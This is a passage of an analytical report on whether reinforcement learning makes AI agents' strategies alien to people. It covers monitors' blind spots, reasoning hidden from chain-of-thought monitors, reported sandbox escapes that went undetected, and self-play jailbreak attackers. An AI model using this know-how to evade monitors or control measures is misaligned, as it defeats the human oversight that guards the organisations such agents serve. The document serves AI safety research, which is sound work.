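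A strategy can also be improbable just because it is long. If each of twelve steps has a one-in-ten chance, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-trillion chance. But if each step earns some reward, training can learn the steps one after another, and no single step is rare. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result, that under extra assumptions, exploring step by step depends on coverage of single steps, which is a much milder condition than coverage of whole sequences. The strategies that training can't reach are the improbable ones with no rewarded stages along the way.

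### Three pressures on resemblance

Rewards can push an agent away from human strategies for different reasons, and each should leave different traces.

Most rewards depend only on whether the agent completes the task, not on how closely its methods resemble a human's. An agent trained on such a reward should abandon human methods only where another method earns more reward and the agent has happened on it often enough. It should therefore lose much of its resemblance to humans in tasks that people do badly, and little in tasks where human practice is already close to the best available. This kind of reward doesn't favour hiding, so the new strategy may well be easier to notice than the old one.

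A reward can also favor using fewer steps. If a developer subtracts 0.01 for every step, a version of the strategy that skips 20 steps gains 0.2, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about seven. The agent would keep its general approach and drop whatever didn't affect the result, such as explanations, double checks and exploratory commands. Its written reasoning would probably become terser and harder to read before its actions changed much, because words are the easiest thing to cut. A monitor would then have less evidence. By the earlier rule of thumb, if a record of a given length lets a defender miss only 1% of attacks, a record half as long lets her miss 10%. On the other hand, an intruder that makes no typing errors and never rereads a manual doesn't look much like a person, which may help a monitor detect it.

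The third pressure arises when reward falls because a monitor objects. The 52% in the table shows the effect on two harmful strategies, but the agent could also respond by behaving honestly. Suppose it starts with honest work at 90%, the known attack at 9.9% and the alien attack at 0.1%. Relative to the known attack, honest work earns 0.3 less and the alien attack 0.5 more. With β at 0.1, training gives these shares:

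| | Honest work | Known attack | Alien attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor in training | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Monitor's flag costs the known attack 0.2 | 22% | 6% | 72% |

The monitor has nearly eliminated the attack it can recognise, but harmful behaviour has fallen only from 85% to 78%. Penalising one option leaves the ratio between the others unchanged, so the alien attack is still 3.3 times as common as honest work. The outcome would be much better if honest work earned nearly as much reward as the attacks, because it starts out much more common.

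Under this pressure, alarms should fall faster than harm does. A developer could check for this by keeping a second monitor, or a group of human reviewers, out of training. If the training monitor shows a steep improvement and the independent check doesn't, the agent has moved into the training monitor's blind spots. When the reward depends only on the task, there is no reason for the two to diverge this way.

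### Imitation and convergence

An agent might behave like a human intruder through imitation, because it learned from human text, or through convergence, because the network allows few other strategies. Anyone who wants the customer database, for example, has to find access, obtain credentials that open it and get the data out.

Training can remove an imitated strategy once the agent finds one that gets more reward. It can less easily remove convergence, where agents and humans act alike because the task requires it, since an agent that skips a necessary step fails and gets no reward. The paperclip goal that Marks and colleagues elicited from Claude is a nearly pure case of imitation, because no reward explains it. Programs that learned chess and Go without human games are at the other extreme, because anything they have in common with human players must come from the rules of the game.

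Security researchers make a similar distinction. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) calls a detection signal robust if an adversary would find it hard to evade or manipulate. File names are weak signals in this sense, and stronger ones come from the attacker's interactions with the system. The Center's method ranks signals on five levels by how much effort an attacker needs to avoid leaving them. For example, a rule can detect a scheduled task from the typed command that usually creates one, or from the event that Windows records when a task is created. The Center considers the typed command easier to avoid because there are other ways to schedule a task. Many of the weak signals come from human attackers' habits, whereas the strong ones are closer to what the system requires of any intruder.

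If this is right, heavy reinforcement learning should change an agent's ATT&CK techniques more than its tactics. The agent would still use most of the tactics, because they describe what an intruder needs to do. The order and timing of its actions and its choice of tools would change the most. Detection rules should therefore keep working longer if they look for necessary steps rather than human habits.

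What an agent needs to do depends on the situation, though. The agent that assembles the database from reports it is allowed to run doesn't need a stolen password, and an agent altering records doesn't need to extract any data. Agents' strategies may also converge on something other than human strategies. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier formal work in which reward-maximising behaviour tended to involve seeking power, whatever the goal. Very capable agents could converge on strategies that few people have had the means or the inclination to try.

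The cleanest way to tell imitation from convergence would be to train a second agent in the same network without human data. Steps that this agent discovers are convergent, and steps that appear only in the agent trained on human text are imitated. However, as Foster and colleagues describe, a program that starts by acting at random will almost never complete an intrusion. The test therefore works only in simplified networks or with rewards for partial progress.

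Researchers could instead make a familiar step unnecessary by giving the agent an account that already has full access, then check whether it still searches for an administrator's password. If it does, that looks like imitation. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because an agent that imitates a sensible human attacker well would also skip the search when it already had access.

The survival of a habit through training is informative only if the habit carries some penalty. Under the formula, strategies with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had before training, so a harmless human quirk can last indefinitely without being necessary. A human-like step is much better evidence of convergence if it survives even though the agent regularly tries alternatives with a smaller penalty.

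### How far the starting model stays in charge

Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the idea that human-like characters survive post-training, in which fine-tuning is conditioning. The model updates on training examples as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. This is close to the Bayesian reading of the penalised objective. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

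Whether training moves an agent away from human strategies depends largely on whether post-training teaches anything new or only brings out what the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that with current training, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one, which fits the view that training mostly narrows the range of solutions a model finds.

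They expect trouble for their account if developers train models on tasks that no human character could plausibly perform, such as interpreting raw genomic data or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But people have broken into company networks for decades, through typed commands, and have written about it at length. On this view, intrusion might be one of the last areas in which agents stop behaving like people. However, training text now includes accounts of earlier AI systems, so a future agent may imitate its predecessors, including any odd methods that incident reports attribute to them, though defenders would be able to read the same reports.

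Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects among human-like characters. In their example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch between characters according to what holds the user's attention, although none of the characters has engagement as a goal. Its behaviour at any moment would look human, and a monitor could infer the system's purpose only from the pattern of switching. An intruder of this kind could look like a helpful administrator in one hour and a careless contractor in the next. Each step would match something in B, the record of ordinary work, so a monitor would have to consider the whole sequence.

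Some of an agent's strange actions are mistakes rather than strategies. Marks and colleagues attribute many un-human mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model trying to play a human-like character but lacking the ability to do it well. A monitor that flags strange actions will flag many of these mistakes, though they should make up a smaller share of its flags as models improve.

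### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

Cohen and colleagues doubt that keeping an agent close to its starting model gives much protection. The starting model only imitates people, and it has to assign some probability to things people would never do. An agent can therefore diverge only slightly from the starting model but a lot from people.

The proof concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the behaviour it has seen, and favours short programs. One possible explanation is that people act normally until some event that has never occurred, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no data from before the event can rule it out. Its program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight, and an agent can exploit that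 weight when the event occurs. The agent's divergence from the imitator is bounded by the extra length of the program, however long the agent keeps acting. More training data helps only because the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complicated, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

The authors acknowledge that no real system learns this way. The bound may also be loose in practice. They call the fixed part of the extra program small because it needs little more than a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but it would surely take more than the 14 to 29 bits that the budgets in their experiment allow.

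That experiment is more persuasive about present models. An agent that started as the open model Mixtral played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Cohen and colleagues capped the total divergence per conversation at 10 or 20 nats, the unit of D when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the starting model does in about one conversation in 22,000. Always using the alien strategy in the first table would require 6.9 nats. A strategy with a starting probability of one in a trillion would require 27.6, which is more than either cap.

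With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, which the agent could collect repeatedly. It used much of its budget at the start to switch to silence. Staying silent then used little more, because Mixtral tends to continue an established pattern. The agents with 10 nats learned silence less reliably. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. The authors doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 looks like this.

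So a model can stay formally close to an imitator and still do something very rare among people. But the silent strategy was also simple. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts from the original model and the 20-nat agents, and in 96% of comparisons it judged the original model's to be more complex or unpredictable. A monitor would notice a silent teacher at once and could predict its next move perfectly. If reinforcement learning tends to amplify simple behaviours, as Cohen and colleagues argue, some alien strategies will be easy to detect, at least as long as the reward doesn't favour concealment.

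The budget also measures the average evidence, in the sense of the likelihood-ratio test, that one conversation gives a monitor who knows the starting model exactly and reads everything the agent writes. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. A developer may have that knowledge and access, but a hospital with a few hundred log entries and no copy of the starting model would get far less evidence.

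### Limiting optimization on purpose

Developers could choose to optimise less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which takes a base distribution of actions, such as what people are likely to do, ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the main guarantee, which is that the expected cost of picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of acting as the base distribution does, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

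The guarantee works because picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, as *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows. In the two-strategy example, the alien strategy's probability could rise from 0.1% to at most 1% with a top-10% quantilizer, or 10% with a top-1% one. These limits don't depend on the size of the reward. The penalised objective raised the probability to 96%, and a larger reward would raise it further.

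The guarantee covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at every step, the factors multiply, so two successive top-10% choices can make a sequence 100 times more likely. MIRI reports that Taylor found poor behaviour in repeated games. Carey proves that the quantilizer has the best guarantee when the part of the goal that designers left out can only do limited good, and that it has no guarantee when that part is unbounded. In three simulated tasks, his quantilizers beat agents that maximised a faulty reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two.

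A quantilizer would keep an agent's behaviour within what rules written for people can cover, but it would also preserve any human wrongdoing in the base distribution. If the base is an imitator, the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe still applies, because a strange action to which the imitator assigns too much probability can become 1/q times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. Their version gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible model of human behaviour assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the people the imitator learned from. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues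 accept that it could limit how far an agent surpasses people. A commercial developer might accept that limit, but a criminal training his own agent would have no reason to.

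## Experiments in games and language models: does reinforcement learning find new strategies?

A decade ago, reinforcement learning found strategies in board games that people did not use. Games still give the cleanest measurements, because every move is recorded and millions of human games show what a person would probably have done instead.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one in March 2016. Google DeepMind trained it in two stages, much like a language model. It first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then played against versions of itself and learned from its mistakes. During a match, it also searched through possible continuations before choosing a move.

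On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where few professionals would have considered playing. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to the program, told Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a person choosing that move. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

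The commentators noticed the move at once but misjudged its purpose. They were in a much better position than a security analyst, because they could see the whole board and knew that AlphaGo's objective was to win. Some of its other moves looked weak because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. An observer who expected it to play for a big lead, as many people do, would mistake the safer move for an error.

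AlphaGo also made real mistakes, notably in the game it lost, so "it must be a mistake" was a reasonable first guess. An analyst who sees an agent do something odd might guess the same, so even when an alien strategy triggers an alert, the analyst can dismiss the strategy as an error.

Honest players also make one-in-ten-thousand moves fairly often, because a position can offer many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each position offers 200 such moves. The chance that a person plays one of them is then 2%, so an honest player who makes a hundred moves in a game will play about two. If a monitor flagged every move this improbable, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

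### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero is one of the self-taught programs mentioned earlier, so anything it has in common with human players comes from convergence, not imitation. According to Hassabis, it learned chess within hours and beat the best specialised chess programs of the time. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. Much of what people know about chess therefore seems to come from the game itself.

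Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the rest, meaning ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They represented an idea as a direction v in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while evaluating a position. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several worse lines that it had considered, and solved

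minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and the worse line. The constraint asks for something that is more present in the chosen plan throughout, and minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most of the entries in v at zero. (For plans whose point is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

This gave them far too many candidates, so they filtered the list. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas it learned late in training. They then checked whether each idea was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and testing that version on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A last filter kept only ideas they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, and removed 27.1% of the remaining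 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried a set of puzzles built from three or four of these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
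|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Because of how Schut and colleagues scored the answers, the table measures how well a person can predict AlphaZero's next move. Experts got considerably better at this after seeing a few examples, but were still wrong more than half the time.

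The players improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small to reflect the variation between ideas, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this strong do that anyway.

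One example of an "alien" idea was to prepare, several moves ahead, a position in which giving up the queen brings a lasting advantage but no immediate gain. The idea combined familiar elements in a new way, and the grandmaster who studied it called part of one such plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on it before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another idea, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards, because AlphaZero prioritized gaining space over winning back material.

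An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final stage the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on the strategies they knew best. Analysts trained this way might do the same.

So people can learn to understand some alien strategies, but the study doesn't show what share. The filter had already removed nearly everything that another copy of AlphaZero found hard to learn, and the pupils were among the best players alive. They also saw AlphaZero's calculations, while the victim of a stranger's agent would not have access to that agent's calculations.

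### Is alien play easier to spot?

Spotting unusual play requires a good model of ordinary play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built one called Maia. They trained an AlphaZero-style network on human games from the website Lichess and removed the search, so that it picks the move a person would probably make rather than looking for the best one. They tested Maia on nine skill levels, with 10,000 games at each, and compared it with two standard chess engines, Stockfish and Leela.

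Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than either engine. Each of its nine versions was also most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from, which was not true of any version of the engines. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look made it weaker but not more human. The strongest version of Stockfish was the best predictor even for most weak players, presumably because people often find the best move and a weakened engine makes different mistakes than they do.

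Leela, which uses AlphaZero's design and learned by playing itself without any human examples, matched people's moves more often than the limited versions of Stockfish did. Yet Stockfish at that time judged positions with rules written by human experts. An agent's training history is therefore an unreliable guide to how human its behaviour will look.

Programs that imitate people have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia predicts 51.6% of moves and the newest version 57.1%. GPT-3.5, a general language model from 2022, predicts 53.7%, so it evidently learned a good deal from text about how people play chess, though it also saw the earlier moves of each game, which the original Maia did not. People vary, and even the best imitator mispredicts about 43% of moves, so a single departure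 from the predicted move means almost nothing.

Cheating detection in chess gets around this by adding up many moves. The standard method comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, and FIDE, the international chess federation, uses it. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) sets it out. For each position i, a model fitted to millions of games gives the probability rᵢ that an honest player of a given strength would choose the engine's favourite move. Let mᵢ be 1 if the player did choose it and 0 otherwise. The test score is

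z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

which is the number of matches beyond what one would expect, measured in standard deviations. A score above about 4 raises a flag.

Suppose a player faces 200 positions and an honest player of that strength would match the engine half the time. (These numbers are invented, and the scores are averages.)

| Moves taken from an engine | Expected matches | z |
|---|---|---|
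| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 105 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 14.1 |

A player who copies an engine on every move is easy to detect, but one who copies only ten moves is almost undetectable and may still gain a lot. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that rare, well-timed help can have a disproportionate effect on results. The same would apply to an agent that works like any other administrator all week apart from one decisive action.

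The threshold has to be high because officials check so many players. If the model is accurate, an honest player scores above 4 about once in 30,000 tests, so 100,000 tests of honest players would still produce about three false positives. *Chess Signatures of Play* notes that Regan warns about this effect. Network teams face the same base-rate problem, although chess officials have a much better model of honest behaviour than those teams are likely to get.

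Regan's method works because strong engines play differently from people of a given strength, and officials know in which direction they differ. It combines anomaly detection, with human play as the baseline, and signature detection, with the engine's favourite move as the signature. The method detects superhuman play, so a program such as Maia, set to the right level, should match the engine about as often as a person does and score near zero. This is probably the clearest evidence available that an agent is harder to notice when it is human-like in the "like an employee" sense.

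*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* describes a partial remedy, which is to compare a player with his or her own past games as well as with people in general. Monroe and colleagues mention earlier work that identified individual players from a few games. An impostor that plays like a human may still not play like the account's owner. The equivalent on a network would be to compare a login with that administrator's own habits, which might expose a thief whose behaviour is normal for administrators as a group.

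### Language models: sharpening or discovery?

AlphaZero could explore freely because each game takes little compute to play. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't help language models find new strategies, and the question has been in dispute since. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

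An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. The starting model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The trained model has a 60% chance per attempt on eight out of ten problems and no chance on the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when given few attempts at a problem, but the starting models overtook them when given many. The trained models' lines of reasoning were already among those the starting models could produce, so training mostly made the models more reliable at using abilities they already had. The range of problems they could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results.

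Only distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, introduced new patterns of reasoning. This matters for monitoring because a model can use an alien strategy without discovering it, as long as another model did and its outputs ended up in the training data.

Pass@k counts correct answers, so it can't distinguish a model that solves a problem in a new way from one that solves it in the old way. With hundreds of attempts, a model may also get a short numerical answer right by luck. Yue and colleagues partly addressed the first limitation by checking how probable the trained model's reasoning was under the starting model, but "already in the distribution" can describe reasoning that the starting model produces often or almost never.

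Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA replied within weeks with ProRL. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks, and reported gains even on problems that the starting model never solved, however often it tried. Last year's count by Wu and colleagues supported the opposite conclusion, since more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view from Yue and colleagues. A curriculum means choosing or ordering the training problems so that the model can make progress on each before it faces harder ones. The earlier point about rewarding an improbable strategy stage by stage is a reason to expect this to help. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026), published a month later, still summarizes recent analyses as suggesting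 that reinforcement learning "often sharpens solutions already accessible" to the starting model. It also points to newer methods that reward novelty or diversity to overcome this limitation.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ordinary training on a fixed set of problems seems mostly to sharpen what a model can already do, while longer or better-organised training can apparently go further. The 2025 results also don't establish a limit on what AI systems can discover. Hassabis mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches through possible programs and found a new way to multiply matrices. Such a search tries and scores candidates over a long period and keeps the promising ones, and pass@k on a single model doesn't measure what that process can find.

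The dispute also matters less for monitoring than it seems to, because under the reward formula from the previous section, training can turn a very rare strategy into the usual one. Yue and colleagues would fairly call this sharpening, but the strategy may still be new to a security team.

Conversely, a model might find a solution that its starting version could never have reached but that any experienced engineer would recognise. To find out whether training makes agents more alien, researchers would have to compare the trained model's strategies with those of people. The experiments on sharpening compare them only with the starting model's.

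### Attack prompts that surprise the starting model

One experiment comes closer to misbehaviour. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single language model play both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, with the aim of making the defender safer. The attacker rewrote a request to draw a harmful answer from the defender, or to make it refuse something harmless. The defender tried to answer safely without refusing too much, and a separate classifier judged the result.

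Liu and colleagues tested whether the attacker had learned anything new by measuring how improbable its prompts were under the starting model. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each word or piece of a word.

| Who wrote the attack prompts | Perplexity to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.62 |
| Attacker trained by self-play | 20.00 |
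| Attacker trained by self-play and on ordinary examples | 24.74 |

(The paper's main text attributes the 8.62 to an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Its appendix attributes it to the starting model, which fits the rest of the analysis better.)

Training clearly changed what the attacker wrote. How far it moved is harder to judge, because perplexity mixes two things. Averaged over the text,

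ln(perplexity) = D(attacker‖starting model) + H(attacker)

where D is the divergence used throughout the theory and H, the entropy, measures how varied the attacker's own choices are. An attacker that simply writes in a less repetitive way will score higher even if it has no new ideas. Liu and colleagues did find the trained attacker's prompts slightly more diverse in meaning, by about 4%, so some of the rise may come from variety.

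The figure is even weaker evidence about human monitors, since it involves no human readers. A prompt can have high perplexity for a language model because of an odd turn of phrase and still be easy for a person to understand. Some defences also treat high perplexity as a warning sign, and against those defences, training would have made the attacker easier to catch.

The attacker even earned extra reward when the classifier gave its rewritten request the same label as the original, harmful or benign. This encouraged it to fool the defender while keeping the request's purpose recognisable to the classifier. An attacker that also had to get past a monitor would face a different pressure.

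Liu and colleagues ran a second test that bears more directly on human-likeness. They gave GPT-4o about 250 prompts from each of two trained attackers and asked it to pick the main tactic in each prompt from a list of 35, which earlier researchers had compiled from real users' conversations with chatbots. The attacker that had trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time. The self-play attacker used several tactics, none of them more than 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play uncovers genuinely novel strategies.

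The test can't support that. GPT-4o had to choose one of the 35 known tactics every time, so it would have labeled an alien tactic as the human one it most resembled. The results do show that a defender who keeps changing stops an attacker from settling into a single routine. This matters for signature detection even if every tactic is human, because one rule could cover most of the prompts from an attacker with a single routine, while the attacker facing a changing defender would require at least several.

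The defenders' results hint that the learned attacks had something in common with known ones. For the largest model tested, training against the self-play attacker cut the success rate of a standard set of disguised harmful requests from 74% to 37%, while training only on fixed prompts cut it to 51%. But both defenders had a rate of about 10% on a set of jailbreaks that had circulated among users, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

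### What carries over to open environments

Of these cases, AlphaGo's training most resembles that of an AI agent, because it began with human examples and then learned from results. It still came to play moves that people would almost never choose. Starting with human examples therefore doesn't keep an agent human-like indefinitely if it gets enough practice and a reliable signal of success.

A real company network gives an agent few chances to practice and little clear feedback. AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and each ended in a clear win or loss. An agent can't break into the same hospital's network that many times, and it may not learn for weeks whether a particular step was a good one. Simulated networks remove much of this difficulty, and researchers have trained attacking agents in them. Coding tasks are somewhere in between, since a developer can run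 millions of them but the tests that score them are often imperfect.

Chess may also make nonhuman play look easier to detect than it is elsewhere. There is one goal, every move is visible, and officials can use an engine to see what unusually good play would look like. No comparable program exists for a company's network, where a strange action might be a brilliant strategy, an error, or an employee's usual way of doing the monthly accounts. Also, nobody trained Stockfish or AlphaZero to avoid Regan's test. They play unlike people because that wins games, and they aren't rewarded for hiding it.

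The language-model experiments study the right kind of system, but mostly on problems with a single correct answer, where researchers record whether the model found the answer but seldom how. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* uses a benchmark in which several labelled procedures lead to the same answer, so researchers can see which procedure a model chose, but it does not use the benchmark to study reinforcement learning. A similar experiment for agents would give people and trained models the same open-ended task, label the strategies each used, and then test separately whether a monitor notices the strategies, understands them and can predict the next step.

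## Experiments on reading an agent's written reasoning

The strongest case for the idea that imitation helps oversight is that an agent plans in a language it learned from people. Reinforcement learning may lead it to actions that appear nowhere in ATT&CK, but it may still write down a readable reason for them. Suppose an agent sends a customer database out through a print server, which no analyst has seen a thief do. An analyst could still understand the theft at once if the agent had written beforehand that nobody checks what the print server sends. By contrast, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero saw only its moves and had to work out the ideas for themselves.

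This text may also be candid, because in ordinary reinforcement learning developers reward the answer or the finished task, not the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. For the agent that quietly assembles a database from reports it is allowed to run, this text may be the only evidence. Relying on it is risky, though. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

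### How much reading helps

These experiments follow the design that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their coding agent could earn reward either by solving the problem or by cheating on the tests, and a second language model read the agent's chain of thought for signs of cheating. Korbak and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehavior than one that sees only actions.

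In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built a similar environment that shows how researchers can tell when an agent has cheated. The agent gets a programming exercise and two tests its code must pass, while the researchers keep a third test hidden. Code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden one was probably written to pass only those two tests, without solving the problem.

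OpenAI extended the approach to a suite of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), and Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The suite's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of good behaviour it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

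The score does not reflect how rare misbehaviour is. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 harmful ones, the monitor that scores 0.72 would produce 80 true alerts and almost 100,000 false ones. Korbak and colleagues note, however, that even a monitor with many false alarms is useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

Some of these tests are interventions, in which researchers change something about a task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the reasoning reveals that the change affected the model. A model's behaviour varies between attempts even when the task stays the same, so Guan and colleagues also released a way to filter out cases in which this noise dominates.

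GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reveals less incriminating information about its misbehaviour in its chain of thought than earlier models did, according to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested the model both under normal conditions and with an incentive to evade monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra independently. It found that Astra could solve much harder problems than its predecessors without visible reasoning, and could better control what it wrote when it did reason visibly, according to the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

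AISI has also tested monitors that see only an agent's actions, not its reasoning. The agents had to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, managed 32%.

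The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated operations. Detection statistics would predict this, since a long series of unusual steps gives a monitor more evidence than a short one. The high refusal rate also fits a remark in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. But without a second monitor that reads the reasoning in the same runs, we can't tell how many of the escapes reading it would have caught.

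### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model has to write down its reasoning on hard problems only if it can't do much between one written word and the next. Gould, Ward and colleagues measured how much models can do without written reasoning by having them answer over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, in subjects including mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning. They defined a model's time horizon as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

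This horizon had doubled roughly every year for six years and reached just over three minutes with GPT-5.5. Gould and colleagues also measured difficulty by how much an older reasoning model, o3-mini, had to write to solve the same question. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was more than 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words of reasoning that a monitor would not see.

Their median forecasts were that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra passed seven minutes within months and may have passed 25. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years, and going from 3 to 40 nearly four. AISI used only mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网, it found that Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about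 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that take six minutes or less.

All these figures are rough because they depend on estimates of how long people need for the tasks. Astra also scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which makes the upper end hard to measure. The wider range given there is eight minutes to an hour, and even eight minutes is well ahead of the forecast.

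Part of the jump may come from Astra's design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. The model can then carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it out. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that designs of this general kind could lose the safety advantages of written reasoning.

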